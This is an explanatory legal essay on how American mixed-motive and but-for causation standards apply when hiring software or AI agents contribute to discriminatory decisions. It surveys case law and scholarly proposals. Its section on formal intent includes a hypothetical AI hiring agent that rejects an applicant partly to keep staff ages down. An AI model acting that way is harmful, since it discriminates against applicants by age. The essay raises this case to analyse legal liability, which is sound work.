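# Attributing motive to automated decisions under mixed-motive legal standards

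## How the law asks about motive when there was more than one reason

Many laws forbid a decision only when it is made for a bad reason. An American employer may generally dismiss a worker for lateness, or for no stated reason, but not for the worker's race. A public school may let a teacher go, but not as punishment for the teacher's opinions. Decisions often have several reasons, so courts and Congress have had to work out what happens when a forbidden reason and a permitted one were both present. Lawyers call these mixed-motive cases. Judges developed the rules for decisions by human bosses, zoning boards and legislatures, and now have to apply them to decisions involving a scoring system or a language model.

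Suppose a 58-year-old woman applies to run a warehouse. The employer uses an outside company's software, which scores her application 41 out of 100, partly because she graduated from college in 1990. A recruiter sees the low score and that she has never managed a night shift, and rejects her. The employer may reject her for lacking night-shift experience but not for her age, which her graduation year indicates fairly well. Whether she has a claim depends on which statute she sues under, what the recruiter would have done if her score had been higher, and which side has to prove it. A court would start from the same cases if a human assistant had marked her down for her age.

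Verstein, in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives* (2018), compared how American law treats motive in areas from insider trading to income tax, and found that courts commonly use four standards, though more than a thousand can be defined. Depending on the standard, the forbidden reason must have been the main reason, the only reason, a reason without which the decision would have been different, or just one of the reasons. The choice of standard can settle a case by itself. In Verstein's example, a boss who fires someone for one good and one bad reason loses if the bad reason was race, but wins if it was age or disability.

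### What counts as intent

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, meaning worse treatment because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact is an unjustified unequal effect on a protected group, which some statutes make unlawful without proof of intent. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, covers both. An employer violates it by refusing to hire a man because he is Black, or by using a written test that makes no reference to race but screens out Black applicants at a higher rate and measures something the job does not require. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds governments, forbids only intentional discrimination. The Trump administration has pushed to eliminate disparate impact claims, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

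*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) gave discriminatory intent a narrower meaning than intent has in ordinary speech. Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service examination above every non-veteran, whatever their marks, and nearly all veterans were men. Helen Feeney argued that people intend the natural and foreseeable results of what they do, so legislators who could foresee the harm to women must have intended it. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the legislators knew about the harm but ruled against her. It held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a course "at least in part 'because of,' not merely 'in spite of,'" its harm to a group. The Court found that Massachusetts had chosen its policy to reward veterans, despite the effect on women.

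A law's effects can still be evidence of its purpose. The Court reasoned that if no neutral ground could plausibly explain a law's impact, the impact itself would show that the neutral wording was a cover. Feeney could not rely on that inference because the preference also pushed large numbers of male non-veterans down the lists. How far statistics can support such an inference is again an open question. Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split* reported that the justices have agreed to decide what type of evidence a plaintiff needs to claim that a neutral-looking admissions policy is racially discriminatory.

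Intent also does not require malice. Harper (2010), in *The Causation Standard in Federal Employment Law*, points to a line of Title VII cases in which taking the trait into account was enough to establish intent. For example, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power charged women more than men for the same pension because women on average live longer. The actuarial tables were sound, and using them did not require any dislike of women. The Supreme Court still found a violation because the department had set each woman's contribution by her sex.

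### Two motives, and who has to untangle them

Feeney had no proof of a bad motive. In *Mt. Healthy City Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), there was proof of a bad motive, but there was also a good one. Doyle, an Ohio schoolteacher without tenure, had told a radio station the contents of a school memo on teachers' dress, a disclosure protected by the First Amendment. He had also made obscene gestures at pupils, which were not protected. The school board gave both as reasons for not renewing his contract.

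The Court did not want Doyle's call to the radio station to leave him better off than a teacher with the same record of misconduct who had stayed silent. It therefore split the burden of proof, so that the employee must first show that protected speech was a "substantial" or "motivating" factor in the decision. The employer can then avoid liability by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it would have made the same decision without the speech. Under the Constitution this same-decision defence is complete, meaning that an employer who proves it has not violated the employee's rights.

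The Court extended the scheme to equal protection the same day, in a footnote to *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. If the plaintiffs had shown that race was part of the reason, the village would have had to prove that it would have refused anyway, but they did not show this. The opinion is better known for its list of evidence that may reveal a hidden purpose: the size of the effect, the history behind the decision, the sequence of events leading to it, departures from normal procedure or from the usual criteria, and what the decision-makers wrote and said at the time.

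### Asking the employer for its true reasons

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) brought the mixed-motive problem into Title VII. Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm where 7 of the 662 partners were women. The firm admitted 47 candidates and put Hopkins on hold. She had played a key part in winning a $25 million State Department contract, and the trial judge found that no other candidate that year had a comparable record of securing major contracts. Supporters and opponents alike described her as harsh with staff, but some partners minded the harshness because it came from a woman. One called her "macho", another recommended a course at charm school, and the partner who explained the decision to her advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. The judge found that the complaints about her manner were genuine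 and that sex stereotypes had also played a part.

Four justices, in an opinion by Justice Brennan, said that sex plays a motivating part in a decision if the employer, asked for its reasons at the moment of the decision and answering truthfully, would include that the candidate was a woman. Brennan insisted that this inquiry is not hypothetical in the way that but-for causation is. To find a but-for cause, a court has to imagine the decision without that factor and conclude that it would have been different. The truthful-answer test requires only a full list of the reasons the employer actually had.

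Brennan used an analogy from physics to argue for looking first at the list of the employer's reasons. Suppose two forces push an object, and either alone would have moved it. The object would still move if either one were removed, so under the but-for test neither force caused the motion. Brennan thought it absurd to conclude that the motion had no cause. Likewise, if a firm had two sufficient reasons for turning a woman down, one of them her sex, neither would count as a cause under the but-for test.

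Nobody can ask an employer about its motives and be sure of a truthful answer, so Hopkins had to prove the firm's motive by other means. The firm had asked all its partners for comments, and some of the comments came from stereotypes. The Policy Board, which made the decision, relied heavily on the partners' comments, and nobody at the firm had disclaimed the stereotyped ones. Casual remarks with no link to the decision would not have been enough.

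Once she had shown this, the firm had to prove that it would have put her on hold anyway. The plurality required that the legitimate reason had influenced the firm at the time and was enough on its own to produce the same decision. Proof that the decision "would have been justified" did not meet this standard. The plurality expected that in most cases the employer should be able to offer some objective evidence. It took its reason for placing the burden on the employer from a 1983 labour case about hostility to unions. An employer who acts on an illegal motive creates the risk that nobody can separate the motives afterwards, and it is fair that the wrongdoer should bear that risk.

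No majority agreed on all of this. Justice White thought an employer's credible testimony could be ample proof, even without objective evidence. Justice O'Connor thought Title VII did require but-for causation, and would have shifted the burden only where the plaintiff had direct evidence that the decision-makers relied substantially on a forbidden criterion. Three dissenters would have left the whole burden on Hopkins. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to apply the ordinary civil standard of proof. The judge eventually ordered the firm to make her a partner.

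### Liability without damages

A House committee complained that the plurality's ruling would "permit prohibited employment discrimination to escape sanction", and Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(m), which the Act added, a plaintiff establishes an unlawful practice by showing that race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a motivating factor, "even though other factors also motivated the practice". Congress kept the same-decision defence but moved it to the section on remedies, 2000e-5(g)(2)(B), so an employer who proves it has still broken the law. The court may then issue a declaration, grant some kinds of injunction and award certain legal fees, but it may not award damages or order the employer to hire, reinstate, promote or pay the plaintiff.

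For a dozen years, many courts kept requiring the direct evidence that Justice O'Connor had called for, until *Desert Palace, Inc. v. Costa* (2003). A Las Vegas casino had fired Catharina Costa, the only woman in her warehouse job, after a scuffle with a male co-worker, whom it only suspended. The Supreme Court held that a jury could rely on either direct or circumstantial evidence to find that sex was a motivating factor.

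As written, this is the most generous rule for plaintiffs in American discrimination law, but it has had surprisingly little effect. *Making Too Much of Too Little?* (Sullivan, 2020) offers several explanations, the most concrete of which is about lawyers' incentives. A divided jury may compromise by finding that bias played a part but that the employer would have done the same anyway. The plaintiff then gets no money while the plaintiff's lawyer collects a fee, so lawyers with a client's interests in mind may prefer not to raise the theory. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it is hard to count claims that lawyers chose not to make. Harper blamed lower courts more, because they treated 2000e-2(m) as a separate kind of claim when it could have been the causation standard for every Title VII disparate treatment case.

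### Changing one thing at a time

The 1991 amendment covered five traits in one statute. Age falls under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which uses the same words, "because of", that Brennan had interpreted in Hopkins's case. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) the Court interpreted those words differently, requiring a worker suing over age to prove that age was the but-for cause of the adverse decision (the rejection, dismissal or other harm at issue). The burden never passes to the employer, even after the worker has shown that age was one motivating factor. *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013) applied the same rule to Title VII's ban on retaliation against people who complain of discrimination. *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) applied it to 42 U.S.C. 1981, the post-Civil War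 statute against race discrimination in contracts. Federal employees sue over age under a separate provision, which the Court interpreted more favorably to them in *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020).

Harper objected that the Court in *Gross* had abandoned its earlier reading of identical language and ignored what Congress had signalled in 1991. The majority had reasoned partly that Congress could have added a motivating-factor rule to the age statute when it added one to Title VII, but did not.

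The but-for standard is less harsh than it sounds, because a but-for cause need not be the sole cause. *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination, described the standard test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. If it does, that thing was a but-for cause, and there may be several. When one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, each failure can be a but-for cause of the crash. In *Bostock*, the thing to change was the employee's sex. Suppose a man and a woman are both attracted to men and are otherwise alike. If the employer fires only the man, his sex was a but-for cause, and it doesn't help the employer that his attraction to men also made a difference.

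Harper separates the concepts with an example. A laboratory rejects a woman who has no doctorate, but it would have hired a similar woman with a doctorate or a similar man without one. Her sex was neither the only reason for the rejection nor enough by itself to produce it, but she would have got the job if she had been a man, so she can win under *Gross*-style rules. Suppose instead that the laboratory hires no women and also hires nobody without a doctorate. It would then have rejected a man without a doctorate and a woman with one, so neither her sex nor her lack of a doctorate is a but-for cause, and her claim is weaker even though the laboratory is more prejudiced.

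This is the same problem as Brennan's pair of forces, and it is the strongest objection to but-for causation in this field. *Causation in Civil Rights Legislation* (Bavli, 2021) proposes replacing the but-for test with one from tort theory, the necessary element of a sufficient set. Under this test, a factor is a cause if it belongs to a group of conditions, all actually present, that was enough to bring about the result but would not have been enough without that factor. In the second laboratory, the no-women policy and the applicant's sex were together enough for a rejection. Without her sex, the policy would not have been enough, so her sex counts as a cause. Bavli also criticises the motivating-factor test, on the ground that it leaves juries to judge responsibility by intuition without finding cause and effect. No court is bound to adopt the proposal, but it shows that there are alternatives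 to the two tests the Supreme Court has fought over.

Those two tests are close, because whether the employer would have made the same decision without the forbidden reason is the but-for question in another form. In a Title VII sex case the employer has the burden of proof on that question, and in an age case the worker does. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the woman suing over sex discrimination keeps all her remedies, while the older worker loses the case.

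### The contributing factor

Congress has given whistleblowers the strongest protection. Trevor Murray, who analysed mortgage securities for the bank UBS, told a supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to slant his research. UBS fired him shortly afterwards, during a round of job cuts. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud, and a jury found for him. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that it had to find retaliatory intent.

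The Supreme Court reversed unanimously in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). The employee must show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal, which is a lower standard than a motivating factor. This still requires that the employer treated the employee worse because of the report, but the employee need not also prove ill will. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than the balance of probabilities, that it would have dismissed an otherwise identical employee who had made no report. The Court borrowed language from *Bostock* to describe this step as changing one thing at a time.

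| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | Who must prove what would have happened otherwise | Effect of a successful same-decision defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public employee's free speech (*Mt. Healthy*) | Speech was a substantial or motivating factor | Employer, on the balance of probabilities | No violation |
| Equal protection, neutral rule or decision (*Arlington Heights*, *Feeney*) | Discriminatory purpose was part of the reason | Government, on the balance of probabilities | The decision stands |
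| Hostility to a union (National Labor Relations Act) | Hostility was part of the reason | Employer, on the balance of probabilities | No violation |
| Title VII: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Trait was a motivating factor | Employer, on the balance of probabilities | Violation stands; declaration, some injunctions and fees, but no damages, job or back pay |
| Title VII: retaliation (*Nassar*) | Complaint was a but-for cause | Plaintiff throughout | No separate defence; without but-for cause the claim fails |
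| Age, outside federal employment (*Gross*) | Age was a but-for cause | Plaintiff throughout | The same |
| Race in contracts, 42 U.S.C. 1981 (*Comcast*) | Race was a but-for cause | Plaintiff throughout | The same |
| Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblowers (*Murray*) | Report was a contributing factor | Employer, by clear and convincing evidence | Employer wins |

Some statutes are missing because the Supreme Court has not settled which causation standard applies to them. Harper expected the Court that decided *Gross* to require but-for cause under the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Family and Medical Leave Act.

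### Pretext

Price Waterhouse left a file full of written comments. Most employers leave no such record, and in their cases courts use a method from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). McDonnell Douglas had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic, and refused to rehire him after he joined a protest that blocked the roads to its plant. Under the method, the plaintiff first raises a suspicion of discrimination by showing that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified, that the employer rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications. The employer must then state a legitimate reason for the rejection, but it doesn't have to prove that reason. Finally, the plaintiff gets a chance to show that the stated reason is a pretext, meaning that it is not the real one. The burden of persuading the court that discrimination occurred stays with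 the plaintiff throughout.

The pretext test works badly in mixed-motive cases because, at its third step, the court assumes that the employer had one true reason and decides only which it was. The plurality in *Price Waterhouse* observed that when two reasons were at work, it makes no sense to ask whether the legitimate one was "the true reason". Plaintiffs may plead both theories and let the court decide which applies after they have seen the employer's documents.

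Yet evidence of pretext is often evidence of mixed motives. In Green's case, the Supreme Court said it would be especially relevant if the company had rehired white workers who had done something equally serious. That would show that the blockade alone was not enough for the company to refuse to rehire someone, and that something else, most probably race, was also needed. As Harper notes, it would not show that the company was indifferent to the blockade.

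The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025) concerned a heterosexual woman who lost one post to a lesbian colleague and another to a gay man. The justices held unanimously that she did not need extra evidence at the first step of *McDonnell Douglas* merely because she belonged to a majority group. They assumed, without deciding, that *McDonnell Douglas* applies at summary judgment, when a judge can end a case before trial if no material fact is in genuine dispute. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote separately to question its use. Their best point is that under 2000e-2(m) a plaintiff can win even if the employer's stated reason was part of the truth, so a judge who dismisses a claim because the plaintiff has not shown that reason to be false requires more than Congress did.

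A later petition, *Shelton v. Cuyahoga Metropolitan Housing Authority*, put that argument to the Court as a direct question (Barnes & Thornburg, *Potential Castaway Part 2*). The justices have passed up several chances to reconsider the method. They refused one case in December 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Huber v. Westar Foods, Inc*, 2025) and another the following month (Sheridan and Myers, *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*, 2026). In May 2026 they declined to hear a case brought by two steelworkers from Arkansas (Mealey's, *High Court Won't Review Workers' Challenge To Racial Bias Claims Dismissal*, 2026). Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* reported a further refusal. A refusal to hear a case doesn't decide who is right, and Thomas stressed in *Ames* that the Court has never required anyone to use the three steps, but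 lower courts do use them. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, still applies all three when a plaintiff has no direct evidence of race discrimination.

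## Whose motive counts when a machine takes part in the decision

Under Justice Brennan's truthful-answer test, the recruiter in the warehouse example would mention the applicant's low score and her lack of night-shift experience, but not her age. Age affected the result because the software lowered her score for graduating in 1990. The recruiter and the company that sold the software may not know this, so possibly nobody had her age in mind.

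Legal scholars disagree about how a court should handle a case like this. Some would look only at the people involved, some at what changed the score, and some at how carefully the employer used the tool. A few would treat certain software as having its own intentions. The court's choice among these approaches determines whether the applicant has a disparate treatment claim, which must be settled before weighing her age against the night shifts.

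### Only people have motives

On the traditional view, only something with a mind can have a motive. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, call intent "an inherently human characteristic" and doubt that disparate treatment is relevant to the non-human parts of a system. They object that computer scientists often use "disparate treatment" for any model that takes a protected trait as an input, when the key legal question is whether the alleged discriminator acted out of discriminatory intent.

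Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, reached a similar conclusion about Title VII, though they did not welcome it. A model trained on the decisions of a company's past managers who preferred men will tend to favor men too, even if no one wants it to. Barocas and Selbst described such discrimination as "almost always an unintentional emergent property of the algorithm's use", and thought disparate impact offered its victims the best hope. A review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, argued that if "the computer did it", it is hard to explain under Title VII who has done anything culpably wrong.

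Even if someone did have a bad motive, the software can make it impossible to prove. People leave emails and memos, and lawyers can cross-examine them, but a neural network has only a mass of numbers that its own makers may be unable to interpret. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) gives the example of a judge who sentences offenders using software trained on past sentences. If past judges were biased and ZIP codes track race, the software may learn to give ZIP codes great weight. A defendant could show that its recommendations fall more heavily on one race, but *Washington v. Davis* (1976) requires discriminatory intent for an equal protection claim, so an unequal effect is not enough. The judge who followed the software had no such intent, and there is none to find in the software. If an expert ranked the inputs and ZIP code came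 near the top, the state could reply that the software only burdens poor people more, which *Davis* allows. Many such cases would end before an expert could examine the software.

This view rewards employers for replacing people with software. Under it, an employer is liable for disparate treatment if a recruiter marks down older applicants because they are old, but not if software does the same. Bathaee thinks such a result shows that the intent tests have failed. Disparate impact fills only part of the gap, since it is not available for constitutional claims. Where it is available, an employer can defend a practice as job-related and necessary for the business, and data mining is designed to find whatever predicts success in the job. Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, points out that asking whether such a model is job-related becomes a tautology if "related" only means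 "correlated". A plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. Páez (2021), in *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination*, notes that this is hard when the employer rents its model from a vendor and cannot alter it. Páez also cites success rates for disparate impact plaintiffs of about 19% in federal appeals courts and 25% in trial courts, in sampled years between 1983 and 2002.

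Those figures come from earlier research by Michael Selmi, who is still confident that disparate impact can handle algorithms. Selmi (2022) argues that many algorithms are not black boxes, that they are likely to discriminate less than people do, and that courts can review even the opaque ones for their effects. He also doubts that a court would accept an unexplained correlation as a justification, particularly if the employer built the model on biased data. This is a fair answer to the worry about business necessity, but it doesn't help the defendant in Bathaee's example, who can't bring a disparate impact claim. A defender of the traditional view would have to say that the Supreme Court chose that limit in *Davis*, and that it also leaves people without a remedy against human judges.

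### The people behind the tool

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the program that scores applicants, called the screener, from the program that produces it, called the trainer. People decide what the trainer should predict, which facts about candidates it may use and which past examples it learns from. A company hiring salespeople could have the trainer predict revenue or managers' ratings, and each choice would produce a different screener. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the law should examine these choices because the algorithm itself has no ulterior motives. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* extends the list of human choices to testing, tuning and managing the system once it is in use.

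If someone made one of these choices to keep out older people, a court would have an ordinary bad motive to consider. Kim sees no conceptual difficulty when a prejudiced employer hides behind a biased model, only a difficulty of proof. Proof is hard because deliberate rigging looks the same from the outside as an honest mistake. Barocas and Selbst list several ways to do it, such as skewing the data collection, mislabelling examples, or leaving out the details that would distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

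The question is harder when an employer discovers a bias it did not create. Suppose the warehouse company's personnel director receives a report that applicants over 50 get lower scores, and renews the contract because the software is cheap. *Feeney* seems to protect the company, because the director renewed in spite of the known effect. But Massachusetts, in that case, wanted to reward military service for its own sake. If the report instead showed that the software lowers people's scores because they are old, the company would be closer to the Los Angeles pension department, which lost because it chose to set contributions by sex. An employer that knowingly adopts a rule against older people has made a similar choice, even if a vendor wrote the rule.

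Much depends on what the director learned. A report on average scores shows an effect, but establishing that age itself is the reason takes more work. Because the director's knowledge matters, employers have an incentive not to investigate. To remove that incentive, some scholars would treat a failure to audit and correct hiring software as initial evidence of intent, which the employer would then have to rebut. Courts would have to accept carelessness as a substitute for purpose, and *Feeney* offers little support for doing so.

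Responsibility may also be spread across companies. A vendor may know how its tool works while the organisation using it to decide about people does not. *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against a maker of hiring software, is one attempt to hold the vendor liable. Under the cat's paw theory, American courts can also hold an employer liable when an unbiased manager acts on a biased colleague's input. That theory requires a biased person somewhere in the chain, and there may be none if the software learned from managers who left years ago. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) observe in *Operational Agency* that AI systems act with a high degree of independence yet lack legal personhood. They propose a legal fiction, something the law treats as true for a limited purpose, to help courts trace culpability in these systems. Tracing a decision back to its makers solves the problem only if one of them had the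 forbidden motive.

### Cause without motive

The most direct way to deal with a missing motive is not to require one. European Union law forbids direct discrimination, its nearest equivalent to disparate treatment, even when it is unintentional. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that treating a woman worse because of pregnancy is sex discrimination, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate against women. Employers can justify indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, with good enough reasons, but they can rarely justify direct discrimination.

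Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, applies this to a simple scoring rule. Suppose an employer's paper form takes five points off anyone who went to a girls' school. The employer is liable for direct discrimination whatever the person adding up the marks was thinking, and Kelly-Lyth sees no reason for a different result if a computer takes off the points. Kelly-Lyth, Jeremias Adams-Prassl and Reuben Binns have extended the argument to models that learn their preferences from data. In Britain, a worker can already bring a direct discrimination claim over a manager's unconscious bias. They argue that a model that scores men's habits higher because past recruiters preferred men would be the same bias in automated form.

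British judges have supported this view by using a but-for test. In *Discrimination Law and the Language of Torts in the UK Supreme Court*, Taylor and Elphick credit the test with removing the need to prove malice or intention, but they also think it is too individualistic to serve the wider aims of discrimination law.

The wording of American statutes gives some support to the same approach. Scherer, King and Mrkonich, in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, observe that the words "because of" in Title VII do not on their face require intent. A technician could run the *Bostock* test, which changes one thing at a time, on a scoring program. Kim reads the text more broadly, as a direct ban on "classification bias", the use of schemes such as algorithms to sort workers in ways that worsen inequality along protected lines. This would cover models in which changing the applicant's race on the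 form would make no difference. For example, one company found that employees who lived near work stayed longer. A hiring model built on that finding would probably put some racial groups at a disadvantage, because past discrimination has shaped where people live in many American cities.

Kleinberg and colleagues make the practical case for looking at causes. Human decision-makers may lie about their reasons, and research in psychology suggests that they often do not know them. With access to a screening program, an investigator can change a feature of an application and see whether the decision changes. Reading the code would not be enough, since in general the only way to find out what such a program will do is to run it. If a person makes the final decision, the records can also show each time that person overrode the program. Kleinberg and colleagues say these advantages depend on the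 law requiring companies to keep the training data and every other component of the algorithm, and to let investigators experiment with them. Otherwise, they warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Their argument is mainly about proof, so someone who thinks that only people have motives could accept all of it and use the test results as evidence of what the designers wanted.

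American precedent is the main obstacle to the causation view. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) supports a broad reading of European law but acknowledges that disparate treatment in the United States requires either intent or an explicit classification by the protected trait. The pension department lost because of an explicit classification, so a model that takes sex as an input and lowers women's scores already fits American law. The causation view matters more where a model infers the trait from a proxy, a permitted input that stands in for it. Judges would have to relax the distinction drawn in *Feeney* to cover those cases.

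Another objection is philosophical. According to Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, direct discrimination happens when someone treats a person badly and regards that person's protected trait as a factor in favour of doing so. A scoring program does not regard anything in this way. A facial recognition system, for example, might lock Black women out of their work accounts because its training photographs mostly showed white men. Kelly-Lyth finds it artificial to deny that these women are at a disadvantage because of race and sex. A follower of Campbell and Smith could answer that nobody counted their race or sex against them, and that the category of indirect discrimination exists for such cases. Others doubt that it makes sense to change a person's race and nothing else.

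A defender of the causation view can reply that the employer is the one treating the worker, whatever tool it uses. The wording of the statute matters to this reply. Australian law requires the discriminator to be a "person", and some scholars think a fully automated decision falls outside it. The EU directives provide that there "shall be no direct or indirect discrimination" in employment, with no mention of who does it. Title VII addresses the employer, which is often a company and has no mind of its own either. The reply answers the complaint that nobody discriminated, but it does not show that a mere causal link is as wrong as a hostile decision, so it will not persuade people who think the wrong lies in the hostility.

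### Reasonable care in place of intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, accept that programs have no intentions but argue that this should not excuse the people who use them. They point out that judges have long dealt with people whose thoughts are hard to discover and with corporations that have none. The law sometimes ascribes an intention, as when it treats a person who knows that an act is practically certain to injure someone as having meant the injury, and sometimes asks only whether the person behaved reasonably. Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being, the people who design, maintain and deploy the program would have to act reasonably. In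 their view, replacing a human agent with an AI should generally not lower anyone's duty of care.

Their best argument is about why the law considers a person's actual state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), an online threats case, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the speaker understood how the statements would affect other people. Without that protection, people might stay silent for fear of a mistaken conviction. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear, so the reason for the rule does not apply to it.

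Ayres and Balkin worked this out for defamation and copyright, not for discrimination. If a language model invents a list of crimes for a real person, they would treat the model as a possibly defective product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care to prevent such output, rather than whether the model acted with malice. In hiring, a court might ask whether the vendor tested its scores for differences by age, and whether the employer looked at the results. Páez considers a negligence claim of this sort, in which the applicant would have to show that the employer's lack of care caused the discriminatory effect and that the effect was reasonably foreseeable. Páez concedes that both are hard to establish for a model that nobody fully understands, and suggests reinterpreting foreseeability to make the claim workable.

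The presumption that a program intends its foreseeable consequences is the same one Helen Feeney asked the Supreme Court to apply to the Massachusetts legislature, and the Court refused. If judges adopted it only for software, a state would face a stricter rule when it used a model than when its legislators wrote the criteria themselves. The argument from liberty could justify the difference, since a program has no liberty to lose when a court presumes bad intent. But Ayres and Balkin also insist that the real parties are always human, and the employer would be the one held liable. They do not explain how much weight to give the employer's own liberty to choose staff for any lawful reason.

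Bathaee's compromise is a sliding scale. When AI is only one part of a process that people control, the ordinary tests of intent would still mostly apply. When it acts on its own, liability would depend on how transparent it was, what limits its makers and users placed on it, and how closely they monitored it. Bathaee rejects strict liability, which holds people liable even if they were careful, because nobody can take precautions against results they cannot foresee. The sliding scale could weaken the warehouse applicant's case. A human recruiter made the final decision, so a court might apply the ordinary test and find that the recruiter never thought about her age.

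### Intention without a mind

Some computer scientists define a system's intentions as the outcomes it chooses its actions to bring about, without reference to consciousness. Hal Ashton has proposed definitions of intent for algorithms, based on the kinds of intent in criminal law. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published a general definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues later developed a related definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) and used it to infer the intentions of language models from their behaviour.

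Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition applies to an agent that has beliefs about what its actions will cause, values some outcomes above others, and has more than one action available. Suppose it chose action *a*, which affects an outcome *O*. Let EU(*a*) be the expected utility of *a*, meaning the average value to the agent of what might follow, weighted by probability. Now imagine that the agent had taken a different action *b*, but that *O* would still come out exactly as it does under *a*. The agent intended to affect *O* by doing *a* if, for at least one alternative *b*,

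EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with *O* as it would be under *a*).

In words, if somebody else brought about *O*, the agent would no longer prefer *a* to every alternative. Sometimes this is true only if somebody else brings about several outcomes together. The agent then intended all of them, provided that each one is needed for the condition to hold.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent that fills warehouse posts by itself must either reject an applicant or interview her. Rejecting her earns the agent 3 points for avoiding a manager without night-shift experience and 2 for keeping the average age of the staff down, but loses it 1 because the post stays empty for longer. The total is 4, and interviewing her earns 0, so the agent rejects her. Interviewing her would earn 2 points if the average age would stay down anyway, or 3 if the night-shift problem were already solved. Either way, the agent would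 still reject her. If both were true, interviewing her would earn 5 points, and the agent would do that instead. By the definition, the agent therefore intended both to avoid a manager without night-shift experience and to keep the average age down.

The agent would still have rejected her by 2 to 0 without the points for age, and by 1 to 0 without the points for night shifts, so a but-for test counts neither reason. Harper's example of a laboratory that hires no women and nobody without a doctorate works the same way. The formal definition counts both reasons, much as Bavli's proposed test would.

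The definition can also separate "because of" from "in spite of". If the agent gives no points for age, rejecting the applicant still lowers the average age of the staff, but rejection is worth only 2 points. Taking care of the night shifts is then enough to make the interview the better choice, at 3 points, so the effect on age is a side effect that the agent did not intend. The definition does not match American law everywhere, though. If the agent gives half a point for age, rejection is worth 2.5 points and the interview, with the night shifts taken care of, is still worth 3. The definition again treats the effect on age as unintended, although the agent did count age against her. Under Title VII, a jury could find that a trait with that much influence was a motivating factor.

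The software in the warehouse example is not this kind of agent, because it reads an application and returns a number without trying to bring about any outcome. Language models fit better when they act as agents, but nobody has written down what they value. Researchers have to infer these values from the models' choices, and different sets of values can explain the same choices. Ward and colleagues infer intentions from behaviour, as juries do with people, but researchers can at least test a model thousands of times.

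Lawyers object instead that a program cannot pay damages and that the statute is about what the employer did. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, respond by separating an AI system's legal status from the question of attribution. They cite experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in their goals and developed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. In their view, this achieves the practical results that others hope to get by making AI systems legal persons. An employer could then answer for its hiring agent much as it answers for a human recruiter. The proposal is most convincing for systems that plan and act with little supervision, and it would not help someone whose only complaint is a score of 41.

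### What the applicant would have to prove

The warehouse applicant would need different evidence under each approach.

| Approach | What she would have to prove about her age |
|---|---|
| Only people have motives | The recruiter, or someone else who took part in the decision, counted her age against her. Failing that, and if the statute allows a disparate impact claim, the software puts older applicants at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. |
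| The people behind the tool | Someone designed, chose or kept the software at least partly because it marks down older people, or knowingly adopted age as a criterion. |
| Cause without motive | The software would have given a higher score to the same application from a younger person. |
| Reasonable care | The vendor or the employer failed to take reasonable care, the harm to older applicants was foreseeable, and the failure led to her rejection. |
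| Intention without a mind | The system chose to reject her partly in order to secure an outcome that depended on age, and the employer is answerable for the system's intentions. |

None of these would be enough for her to win. The recruiter also rejected her for lacking night-shift experience, so she would still have to meet the age statute's but-for standard.

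## The causation tests applied to a model's score

An expert can answer the but-for question exactly by rerunning a scoring program with one input changed. How much that answer helps an applicant depends on the statute.

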